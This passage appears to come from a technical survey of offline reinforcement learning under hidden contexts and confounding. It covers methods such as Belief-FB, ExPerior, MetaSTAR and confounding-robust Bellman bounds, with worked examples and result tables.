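Without a simulator, a learner has to infer from the recorded data how the environments differ. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* for the forward-backward representation, which predicts which states policies will reach and uses those predictions to produce a policy for a new reward.

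The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ receives the state, the action and a task vector $z$, but nothing about the layout. If the same position occurs in mazes with different walls, training fits $F$ to the average of futures that never occur together in one maze. Suppose a door beside the agent is open in half of the mazes, and a detour that is always open takes six steps. In the averaged dynamics, each push at the door succeeds with probability 0.5, so getting through takes two tries on average and the agent chooses the door. In a maze where the door is locked, the agent pushes against it forever.

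Bobrin and colleagues observed this kind of interference in a small grid with movable doors. Most task vectors agreed on the action at a given position when they trained a model on either of two layouts alone, but not when they trained it on a mixture of layouts. In a larger maze, an agent following the ordinary model's policy tried to move through walls.

Their first remedy, *Belief-FB*, adds an estimate of the hidden dynamics. A transformer reads the transitions $(s,a,s')$ from one episode and outputs a vector $h$. It receives no rewards or layout labels, and it ignores the order of the transitions. A second network predicts each next state from $s$, $a$ and the shared $h$, so its predictions improve if $h$ encodes wall positions or wind direction. Given the state, action and layout, the demonstrator's goal doesn't affect the next state. Unlike InFOM's prediction of distant futures, this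 training therefore does little directly to make $h$ encode goals.

The forward function then takes $h$ as an extra input, but the backward function does not, because adding $h$ there made the results worse. In a new environment, a random exploration policy first collects a short trajectory without rewards. The transformer computes $h$ from this trajectory, and the agent pursues its task with no further training.

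The second method, *Rotation-FB*, also changes how training chooses task vectors. The ordinary method draws many of them uniformly from a sphere, so different layouts interfere with each other in the same region. Rotation-FB draws them around the direction of $h$, with $\kappa$ controlling how tightly they cluster. Bobrin and colleagues prove that if layouts occupy separate regions, the error bound depends on the largest region instead of the total number of environments. The proof assumes that each region has its own model parameters, but the implementation uses one network for all regions. The regions are also broad, since a typical task vector is about 72° from $h$ with the 150 dimensions and $\kappa = 50$ used for the wind task below.

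The experiments used three kinds of environment. In the first, an agent crosses four rooms whose walls and doors vary, and in the second, a point moves through random mazes. In both, the agent sees only its coordinates. In the third, a simulated four-legged ant has to run forward in wind from different directions. The first two each had 30 training and 20 test layouts, and the third had 16 training and 4 test wind directions. The table gives returns on seen and unseen environments. HILP is a zero-shot method that learns distances between states, and the "environment label" model receives the identity of each training environment.

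| Method | Four rooms, seen / unseen | Point mass, seen / unseen | Ant in wind, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 |
| Environment label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 |

Bobrin and colleagues summarise the improvement as up to twice the baselines' returns. In the unseen four-room layouts, Rotation-FB scored three times as much as HILP. With unseen winds, the ordinary forward-backward model scored 250, the same as random actions.

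The model with environment labels memorised the training environments but did not generalise. It did best in every seen environment and worst in every unseen one, because it had not been trained on the new labels. The learned vector $h$ can place a new environment near similar ones. For the ant, the vectors lay almost on a circle, arranged by wind direction, including those for the four directions held out of training.

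Belief-FB's returns rose quickly as the number of training layouts increased to about 25, then rose by less than 3% as more were added. The total number of transitions stayed roughly constant or fell as layouts were added, so the improvement came from more varied data rather than more data. This is clearer evidence that variety helps than InFOM's data experiments, which did not separate variety from quantity. However, these experiments varied the dynamics and did not mix demonstrators with conflicting goals. The maze data came from random or nearly random movement, and the ant data came from an agent trained to run.

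Both methods also depend on the exploratory trajectory. In the two maze tasks, performance was poor when the transformer received less than one 100-step episode, and inputs longer than one episode did not improve it further. Bobrin and colleagues warn that in more complex environments, random exploration may never reach the states that reveal the dynamics. In settings such as medicine, random exploration is not an option.

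## Identifying the hidden context during deployment

Bobrin and colleagues' agents explore at random, form one estimate of the hidden dynamics, and then keep that estimate fixed. An agent can also keep learning about its situation while it works on the task, like a person who finds one door locked and tries the next. An agent whose policy depends only on its current position can't do this, because a failed attempt leaves it in the same position and it tries the same door again.

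### What a finite dataset leaves open

In Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, the case for adapting does not depend on a hidden variable in the world. (This is earlier work than the paper on passive video by some of the same people.) A finite dataset usually fits many MDPs, which agree on the recorded transitions and differ elsewhere. A prior $P(\mathcal{M})$ and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ together give a posterior $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, and the Bayesian objective is the expected return under it:

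$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

Domain randomisation has the same objective, but uses a distribution chosen by a designer rather than one that expresses the learner's uncertainty. Maximising this objective is equivalent to acting in an imaginary world where $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn at the start of each episode and hidden from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call this world an *epistemic POMDP*. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the full state. Here the unseen part is the identity of $\mathcal{M}$, and the history provides evidence about it.

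They prove that the best policy for this objective generally depends on the history, and that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse. The proof uses a line of positions from $-n$ to $n$. The agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of $-1$ at every step until it exits. The exit is at one of the two ends, and the dataset doesn't show which because no recorded trajectory reached either end.

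An agent with memory walks $n$ steps to the right and, if it finds no exit, $2n$ steps back to the left. It takes either $n$ or $3n$ steps, for an average of $2n$. A policy without memory has a fixed probability of stepping right at each position. If it strongly favors the right, it almost never reaches the left end, so it has to wander, and it takes at least about $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 100$, that is at least about 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the agent with memory. A policy that steps left or right with equal probability averages 30,000. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not help, because it only changes which memoryless policy the learner picks.

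Ghosh and colleagues prove that the agent can store the current state and a set of weights on the candidate MDPs instead of its whole history. After each transition, the agent multiplies the weight of $\mathcal{M}$ by $p_{\mathcal{M}}(r, s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the observed reward and next state under $\mathcal{M}$. This rule avoids latching because it does not count the agent's choice of action as evidence.

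### Adapting with an ensemble

A posterior over whole environments is hard to compute. The practical method, APE-V, uses an ensemble of Q-functions instead, each standing for one hypothesis. With $b_k$ as the weight of member $k$, the update is

$$b_k' \propto b_k \exp(-\delta_k^2), \qquad \delta_k = Q_k(s,b,a) - r - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q_k(s',b,a')\right].$$

If two members start with equal weights and have errors of 0 and 2 after one transition, the first member's weight rises to 0.98. The policy takes the weights as an input and is trained to maximise the weighted average of the Q-functions for many random weightings. The approximation is crude because it can't distinguish between two environments with different dynamics but the same values.

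The clearest test is a room with four doors, where the agent must work out which one is unlocked from a photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck. The dataset contains too few photographs for the agent to learn the categories perfectly, so it sometimes misclassifies a new one. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often got out even when only one of its five Q-functions had classified the photograph correctly. A conservative policy built from an ensemble did worse than a single Q-function. It sometimes stood still because each direction had a low value according to at least one member of the ensemble.

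Gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for both a conservative ensemble and a single Q-function. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31%, compared with 23% for the ensemble and 24% for the single Q-function. On standard robot benchmarks the improvement was minor. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave several clearly different hypotheses open, which would leave little uncertainty for adaptation to resolve.

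### Training a policy to be improved

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, September 2026), a position paper, turns this into a general recommendation. If a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting point that can still improve. The paper lists three requirements: memory of what has happened, enough exploration to keep uncertain but promising actions available, and self-correction when those actions fail. The Bayesian policy meets all three. It tries an uncertain action when the expected benefit of learning the result exceeds the expected loss, and then updates its belief.

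Their main argument against conservative training is that its effects are hard to undo. If offline training makes an action almost impossible, the policy may never sample it again, even if one trial would have shown it to be good. Later online training does not reliably fix this, since it often reweights behaviour that the policy already has.

One objection is that conservatism is needed to stop the overestimation of untried actions. Ni and colleagues reply that planning over long horizons can also control overestimation, but they list the problem as an open challenge and accept that some conservatism may remain necessary. Another objection is that adaptation should be left to online learning. They agree when interaction is plentiful, but argue that when it is scarce, starting with a narrow policy wastes the little interaction available.

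The recommendation is based on reasoning and earlier results, not new experiments. Few benchmarks measure whether an offline policy improves as it acts, so Ni and colleagues propose scoring agents over several consecutive episodes in the same environment. They also say that policies can adapt while remaining averse to risk. This matters because exploration can be more dangerous than the example of the two exits suggests. A wrong turn there only wastes time, but giving a patient the wrong drug may rule out a second attempt.

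Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones, and the designer specifies the range of tasks. Ni and colleagues point out that a Bayesian offline learner has to construct this range from its data instead. Demonstrations by people who knew the hidden context are one source of information about the range.

### A prior from experts who knew more

Balazadeh and colleagues developed ExPerior ("experts as priors") for this case. The learner faces a single context $c$, drawn from an unknown distribution $\mu^*$, for $T$ episodes. Beforehand, it receives demonstrations from experts who each saw their own context, drawn from the same distribution. The demonstrations contain states and actions, but no contexts or rewards. The learner observes rewards once it starts acting.

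The experts' actions are informative because the method assumes that they were nearly rational:

$$p_E(a \mid s; c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q_c(s,a)\right).$$

The multi-intention methods used the same formula to assign trajectories to goals. Here it gives the probability of a whole demonstration $\tau$ under a candidate prior $\mu$:

$$P_E(\tau; \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mu}\left[\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} p_E(a_h \mid s_h; c)\, p(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h, c)\right],$$

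where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The expectation over $c$ lies outside the product, so all steps of a demonstration share one context. Offline domain randomisation lacks this feature, and it also ignores why the demonstrators acted as they did. When demonstrators were bold in world A and safe in world B, it wrongly put every day in world A. ExPerior would count a safe choice as evidence for world B and recover the right proportions, provided that the experts really did choose well.

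Many priors can fit the demonstrations equally well. If every expert pulled arm 2 of a slot machine, arm 2 was probably always best, but its chance of paying could be 0.9 or 0.3. Balazadeh and colleagues offer two ways to choose:

- If the user knows the general form of the prior, such as a Beta distribution for each arm's chance of paying, the method picks the parameters that make the demonstrations most likely.
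- If not, it picks the least informative prior that still fits. Formally, it minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is typically uniform, among all priors whose predicted demonstrations lie within a small KL divergence $\epsilon$ of the recorded ones. This is the *maximum entropy* version.

The learner then explores by *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling. In each episode it draws one context from its current belief, acts as if that context were correct, and updates the belief with the rewards and transitions it observes. Contexts that fit these observations poorly become less likely, so exploration decreases without a separate schedule.

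### Why disagreement among experts matters

The value of the demonstrations depends on how much the best action varies between contexts. We can measure this variation by the entropy of the best arm, $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$ bits, where $p_a$ is the probability that arm $a$ is best.

Suppose there are ten arms, but the experts only pulled arm 3 or arm 7, each half the time. The entropy is 1 bit, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten arms were equally likely to be best. The learner has two candidates to compare instead of ten. If the experts had all pulled the same arm, the entropy would be 0 and the learner could copy them.

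In simulations, Balazadeh and colleagues found that ExPerior's regret grew almost in proportion to the entropy of the best arm. If it were exactly proportional, regret with two arms equally likely to be best would be about 30% of the regret with ten. The simulations used ten-armed bandits and up to 64 distributions of contexts, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. The table gives the average regret at low, medium and high entropy.

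| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerior, Beta prior (correct form) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| ExPerior, maximum entropy | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Gamma prior (wrong form) | 39.3 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Normal prior (wrong form) | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |
| True prior, exact sampling | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| True prior, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |

With the correct form, using the demonstrations worked nearly as well as knowing the true prior, but the wrong form could be disastrous. The maximum entropy version avoided that risk. It performed nearly as well as the true prior when both used the same approximate sampling, so most of its extra regret seems to come from the sampling.

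The assumed competence $\beta$ also affects regret. When experts chose the best arm half the time and otherwise picked at random, the Beta version had a regret of 8.6 with $\beta = 1$, about the same as with the true prior (8.5). With $\beta = 10$, which assumes the experts are far more reliable, the regret was 20.1.

The near-linear relationship is an observation, not a theorem about ExPerior. Balazadeh and colleagues prove a bound for a different algorithm, which samples arms as often as the experts did and drops those that are clearly worse. For optimal experts, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, its regret is at most

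$$\sqrt{T \log(TK/\delta)}\; \sum_{a \ne a'} \frac{\sqrt{p_a p_{a'}}}{p_a + p_{a'}}\left(\sqrt{p_a} + \sqrt{p_{a'}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and the sum leaves out arms that no expert pulled. The sum is 0 when one arm is always best, 1.4 in the example with two arms, and 28.5 when all ten are equally likely. The last two differ by a factor of 20, while their entropies differ by a factor of 3.3. The bound does rise roughly in line with entropy when there are only two arms, which is the case that the paper plots, but it does not establish a linear law in general.

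### Hidden goals and hidden hazards

For longer tasks, ExPerior assumes that the context does not affect the transition probabilities, and represents the prior by an ensemble of Q-networks. One version fits the ensemble by minimising an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. This bound averages one loss per network, each covering all the demonstrations, so it does not encourage different networks to specialise in different contexts. The maximum entropy version instead draws its networks from the fitted prior.

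The Deep Sea experiment comes closest to a dataset with hidden intentions. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 30-by-30 grid and moves down one row and one column left or right at each step. The goal is in the bottom row, and the 1,000 demonstrators knew its column, which was always the last one in the first variant and could be any of the 30 in the fourth. ExPerior earned more reward than its competitors in all four variants over 2,000 episodes. Its lead over a learner without demonstrations shrank as the goals spread over more columns, as the entropy argument predicts.

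In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with one patch of weak ice, which the experts can see but the learner cannot. The reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for stepping on the weak ice. The table shows the average return after 90,000 training steps with moderately reliable experts ($\beta = 1$). The ExPLORe method labels the demonstrations with optimistic rewards.

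| Possible positions of the ice | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerior, maximum entropy | 11.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ExPerior, fitted ensemble | 12.0 | 2.1 | 5.4 | −4.3 |
| ExPLORe | −30.7 | −10.6 | −13.0 | 6.0 |
| No demonstrations | −14.4 | −20.6 | −20.4 | −23.3 |
| Best possible | 12.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With nearly random experts and nine positions, both versions of ExPerior scored below −22, while ExPLORe still scored 6.0. ExPerior therefore needs experts whose choices reveal something about the hidden context. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few experiments and none with people.

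### When the context does not hold still

ExPerior's learner benefits from its early mistakes because the context stays the same for all $T$ episodes. With the two slot machines from the first section, one of which always pays, a single pull reveals which one it is. Suppose instead that the paying machine switches with probability $q$ before each pull. For $q$ below one half, the best strategy is to pick the machine that would have paid last time. This fails only when a switch has just happened, so it loses $q$ payouts per pull on average. At $q = 0.01$, this strategy does almost as well as knowing which machine pays. At $q = 0.5$, every strategy loses an average of half a payout per pull, so total regret grows in proportion to $T$. Demonstrations do not help, because they show how often each machine pays but not which one pays now.

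In Frozen Lake, a learner can avoid the ice without identifying the changing context. The ice moves at the start of every episode, but a return of 6 corresponds to reaching the goal in seven moves without touching the ice, presumably by following the edge, where there is never any ice.

The result about changing contexts therefore depends on the standard of comparison. No learner can match an oracle that sees each new context, but a learner may be able to match the best policy that does not see the context. Results on latent MDPs use this second standard.

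### How much experience a latent MDP demands

In a latent MDP, each episode has one of $M$ hidden contexts. Chen and colleagues' bounds for domain randomisation assume that the learner already has a simulator of each context. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that starts with no model and never learns which context an episode had. Earlier work showed that the number of episodes this learner needs can grow at least as fast as $(SA)^M$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For 10 states and 2 actions, $(SA)^M$ is 400 with two contexts and 3.2 million with five.

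Before 2024, the known algorithms either assumed something extra, such as contexts that are easy to tell apart, or needed a number of episodes that grows like $A^H$. Kwon and colleagues gave the first algorithm that avoids this exponential growth in $H$ without such assumptions. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed set of possible rewards, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of episodes of order

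$$\left(M^4 S^6 A^4 H^7\right)^{2M-1} \cdot \frac{M^4 H^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed number of contexts, this bound is polynomial in the other parameters, and its exponent grows linearly with $M$, as in the lower bound. It is still useless as a practical estimate, because with $S = 10$, $A = 2$, $M = 2$ and $H = 100$, the first factor alone exceeds $10^{67}$, far more than $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$.

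A coin example shows where the number $2M-1$ comes from. Suppose a bag holds two kinds of biased coin, and the two biases and the proportion of each kind are unknown. Tossing each drawn coin once reveals only the overall share of heads, and tossing it twice adds one more quantity, so determining all three unknowns takes three tosses of the same coin. The equivalent in a latent MDP is to observe how up to $2M-1$ steps of the same episode vary together.

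The main tool is a result on *off-policy evaluation*, which means predicting what one policy would do from data that another collected. In an ordinary MDP, the data need to cover each state and action that the new policy would visit. Kwon and colleagues show by a counterexample that covering single steps is not enough in a latent MDP. Their lemma instead considers combinations of up to $2M-1$ steps and compares the probability of each combination in each context under the new policy $\pi$ with its probability under the data-collecting policies $\psi$. The coverage coefficient $C(\psi;\pi)$ is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. If $C$ is small and a model predicts the data well on all such combinations, it also predicts the new policy's trajectories well.

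The theorem is about an agent that chooses its own experiments, and its conditions are hard to meet with a fixed dataset. The data must cover the combinations within every context separately, which nobody can check without knowing the contexts. The policies that collect the data also switch at chosen moments and sometimes take a random action, and ordinary records seldom contain such behavior. The lemma also assumes that whoever acted did not see the context, which excludes the experts that ExPerior relies on.

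### Recognising the collector instead of the task

*Offline meta-reinforcement learning* avoids part of this difficulty by using a separate dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ for each training task, so the context is hidden only at deployment. A network called a *task encoder* learns to map a few transitions to a vector $z$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ learns to choose actions based on the state and $z$. For a new task, the agent collects some transitions, computes $z$ from them and follows the policy.

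The weakness is that each task's dataset usually comes from a different collector. For example, one task in the corridor might be to reach the left exit and another to reach the right exit, with each dataset collected by people who were good at that task. Every trajectory in the first dataset turns left and every trajectory in the second turns right, so an encoder can tell the tasks apart perfectly from the turns without using the rewards. If the agent then turns left at deployment and receives no reward, the encoder still identifies the task as reaching the left exit. This failure is called *context shift* because the transitions that the agent gathers differ from those used to train the encoder.

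Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, express the problem with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They split the transitions into $X_b = (s,a)$, which reflects the collector's behaviour, and $X_t = (r,s')$, which reflects the task's response:

$$I(z; X_b, X_t) = I(z; X_t \mid X_b) + I(z; X_b).$$

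A good encoder makes the first term large and the second small. Their method, MetaSTAR, trains the encoder as part of a world model that predicts what follows each action. It adds a loss that pulls together vectors from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks. It also lowers the estimated value of actions the data do not support.

The experiments measured context shift directly by computing $z$ from either recorded data about the new task or data the agent gathered itself. UNICORN is an earlier method based on the same decomposition. The table gives average returns over three runs, and higher is better.

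| Task | UNICORN, recorded / own data | MetaSTAR, recorded / own data |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, unknown direction | 210 / 140 | 236 / 230 |
| Point robot, unknown goal, sparse reward | 40 / 6 | 42 / 21 |
| Cheetah, unknown speed, sparse reward | 238 / 212 | 296 / 260 |
| Cheetah, unknown speed | −32 / −56 | −33 / −60 |
| Hopper, unknown dynamics | 296 / 289 | 276 / 279 |

MetaSTAR almost removed the gap for the ant and reduced it for the point robot, but made no difference to the cheetah with ordinary rewards. On the sparse cheetah task, the paper's text gives a score of 296 for MetaSTAR and compares it with a competitor's score on its own data, but the matching figure is 260. On tasks outside the training range, returns fell from 269 to 59 for the ant and from 36 to 7 for the point robot. MetaSTAR still had the best result of the five methods for the ant, but not for the point robot.

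Qian and colleagues also prove that the distributions of $z$ from two collectors working on the same task differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in total variation. The proof assumes that the encoder's output is within $\varepsilon$ of a distribution that depends only on the task, whoever collected the data. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

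No training objective can make up for missing data. In the corridor, neither dataset shows the reward for turning left when the right exit is the goal, so a world model cannot learn it. The simulated datasets have less of this problem because they contain an agent's whole training history, from early random movement to skilled behaviour, and so include many failed attempts. Records of competent people would contain far fewer failures.

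### Predicting further ahead, and richer task distributions

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) also trains the encoder to help predict what happens next, but over several steps. A second network compresses each state, and a model predicts rewards and future compressed states from the current compressed state, the actions and $z$. Because the model predicts compressed states, $z$ does not have to encode every detail of the observations.

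They bound the error in a policy's estimated value by

$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The reward error $\epsilon^R$ and the transition error $\epsilon^P$ each add up three parts: what the compression loses, what the model gets wrong, and what the encoder gets wrong about the task. The bound itself is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a transition error of 0.01 already allows a value error of 99, when the highest possible return is 100. The breakdown is more useful. Nakhaei and colleagues estimated the three parts during training by giving extra networks the true task label, and in most experiments misidentifying the task contributed the most.

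At deployment, $z$ starts at zero and changes with every transition the agent collects, so these tests do include context shift. Across 9 simulated control environments and 30 robot manipulation environments, multi-step prediction in the compressed space generalised better to new tasks than reconstructing states or predicting them directly. Combining it with a loss that separates tasks worked best. Recurrent and transformer encoders did not significantly outperform averaging the encoded transitions. Agents handled new goals or speeds in a familiar environment much more easily than new environments. When they had to use objects and skills absent from training, every method performed poorly, although more varied training environments helped.

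A third approach changes the form of the task distribution. Most encoders output a single Gaussian, which suits tasks that vary around one typical case but not tasks that form separate groups. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, pass the Gaussian sample through a chain of invertible transformations,

$$f(z) = z + u\, l(w^\top z + b),$$

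where $u$, $w$ and $b$ are learned and $l$ is a smooth function. Several such steps can bend one cluster into several. Their method, FLORA, also lowers its value estimates where two networks disagree.

FLORA had the highest average success rate on each of the eight robot manipulation tasks, which each had 40 training goals and 10 new ones. Its overall mean was 86%, compared with 80% for the best competitor. Most of that lead came from two tasks, sliding a plate (73% against 62%) and pushing an object near a wall (71% against 53%). However, the plate-sliding results varied widely between runs, and another competitor reached 69% on the wall task. Removing either the transformations or the value correction reduced performance.

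These scores do not show whether FLORA withstands context shift, because at test time its encoder reads recorded data about the new task, the easier of the two conditions that Qian and colleagues compared. On the point robot, UNICORN scored 40 in that condition and 6 in the harder one.

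## Bounding the harm when a hidden cause affects both action and outcome

A learner that must commit to a route using only past records needs to know how often a door is locked, unlike an agent that can try the door and turn back. A hidden confounder, like the locked exit in the first section, makes those records misleading. The regulars in that example always acted on perfect information. More often, hidden information influences people's choices without fully determining them, and a learner can then bound the resulting error.

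### A door that looks better than it is

Suppose a door is unlocked on half of all days. Users can see whether it is unlocked, but the dataset does not record this. They try the door with probability 0.8 when it is unlocked and, out of habit, with probability 0.2 when it is locked. Otherwise they take another route, which always gives a reward of 0.7. When they try the door, the reward is 1 if it is unlocked and 0 if not.

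| Out of 100 days | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Users try the door | 40 | 10 |
| Users take the other route | 10 | 40 |

In the records, 40 of the 50 attempts succeed, so an ordinary offline learner estimates the door's value at 0.8 and chooses it over the other route. But a policy that always tries the door would succeed on only 50 of the 100 days. The learner loses 0.2 per day, and more records would only bring its estimate closer to 0.8.

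da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the observed reward and the reward under a policy that imposes the action as

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a,u]\, p(u \mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a,u]\, p(u \mid s).$$

The two differ only in the weight on the hidden variable $u$. The door is unlocked on 80% of the days when users try it, but on 50% of all days. The error can also make an action look worse than it is. If doctors reserve an aggressive treatment for patients who seem severely ill, the treatment can look harmful even when it helps.

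### Limiting the hidden variable's influence

Let $b(a \mid s,u)$ be the probability that a demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the hidden variable is $u$, and let $b(a \mid s)$ be the average of this probability over $u$, which the learner can estimate from the records. A learner that knew $b(a \mid s,u)$ could correct the bias by weighting each record by $1/b(a \mid s,u)$. Successful attempts would get a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and failed ones $1/0.2 = 5$. The 40 successes and the 10 failures would then each have a total weight of 50, which gives the true value of 0.5.

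The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but it can assume that they are not too far from the average. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of an action:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-b(a \mid s,u))}{b(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-b(a \mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. Users try the door half the time on average, so the overall odds of trying it are 1. The odds are 4 when the door is unlocked and 1/4 when it is locked, so the correct value is $\Gamma = 4$.

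Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into limits on the weights. Any probability $p$ satisfies $1/p = 1 + (1-p)/p$, and the last term is the inverse of the odds. Therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{1-b(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{b(a \mid s,u)} \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\cdot\frac{1-b(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}.$$

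(Their paper has the two limits the wrong way round.) For the door, the weights lie between $1 + 1/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma$. Now imagine an adversary who chooses the weights within these limits to make the door look as bad as possible. This adversary changes the explanation of the data, not the inputs that the policy receives. Successes get the smallest weight and failures the largest. Dividing by the total weight gives

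$$\frac{0.8\,(1+1/\Gamma)}{0.8\,(1+1/\Gamma) + 0.2\,(1+\Gamma)} = \frac{4}{4+\Gamma}.$$

This is 0.5 at $\Gamma = 4$, the true value. A learner that maximises the worst case switches to the sure route once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.71.

The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it leaves out a constraint. The average of $1/b(a \mid s,u)$ over all recorded attempts must equal $1/b(a \mid s)$, which is 2 for the door. At $\Gamma = 2$, the adversary's weights of 1.5 and 3 average only 1.8. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that respects this constraint and calls the resulting bound *sharp*, meaning that no tighter bound is valid under the same assumptions. For the door, the sharp bound is $0.9 - 0.1\,\Gamma$ up to $\Gamma = 4$ and $0.4 + 0.4/\Gamma$ beyond that.

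| Worst-case value of the door | $\Gamma=1$ | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the total weight | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Sharp bound | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With the sharp bound, the learner switches at $\Gamma = 2$. This bound never falls below 0.4, because the door was certainly unlocked on the 40 days when users got through. If there is no confounding, the door is worth 0.8, and a learner that assumed $\Gamma = 4$ would give up 0.1 per day by being too cautious.

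### Many decisions in a row

In a longer task, the outcome of an action includes the value of the next state. Write it as $Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. For two actions, the sharp bound then becomes a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \left(b + \frac{1-b}{\Gamma}\right)\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a] + (1-b)\left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}[Y \mid s,a],$$

where $b$ is short for $b(a \mid s)$ and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the mean of the worst $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the recorded outcomes. At $\Gamma = 1$ it is the ordinary equation. As $\Gamma$ grows, the cases in which demonstrators chose something else count increasingly as if they would have ended like the worst recorded ones. At $\Gamma = 4$, the worst fifth of attempts at the door all fail, so the value is $0.625 \times 0.8 + 0.375 \times 0 = 0.5$.

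*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) uses an equation of this kind to learn policies. With more than two actions, the result is a valid lower bound but may not be sharp. The method is tractable because the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. This requires *memoryless* confounding, which roughly means that the hidden variable carries no information from one step to the next.

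Even then, the uncertainty compounds over successive decisions. Suppose a route passes through ten doors like this one, with independent locks, and only someone who gets through all ten earns the reward of 1. The naive estimate is $0.8^{10} = 0.107$, and the true value is $0.5^{10} = 0.001$. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, the bounds on the value of one door are 0.75 and 0.83, so the upper bound is 11% higher than the lower. For ten doors, they are 0.056 and 0.16, so the upper bound is almost three times the lower. Neither range contains the true value, because $\Gamma = 1.5$ understates the users' knowledge.

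A hidden variable that lasts the whole episode is worse. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which actions have no effect. A fair coin fixes the outcome at 1 or 0 before the episode begins, and the demonstrators, who know the result, choose action 1 slightly more often when it is 1. Suppose the probability of choosing action 1 is 0.55 when the outcome will be 1 and 0.45 when it will be 0. Each choice of action 1 then multiplies the odds of a good outcome in the records by 1.22. After ten such choices the odds are 7.4 to 1, so the learner values "always choose action 1" at 0.88 and "always choose action 0" at 0.12, though both are worth 0.5. The distortion of the odds grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and bounds that allow for it must widen accordingly.

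Kallus and Zhou avoid this by assuming memoryless confounding, because otherwise they might have to be "exponentially conservative". Their method does not use a Bellman equation. It looks for the ratio $w(s)$ between how often the new policy and the demonstrators visit each state. Any candidate must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,w(s)}{b(a \mid s,u)} \,\Big|\, s' = k\right] = w(k)$$

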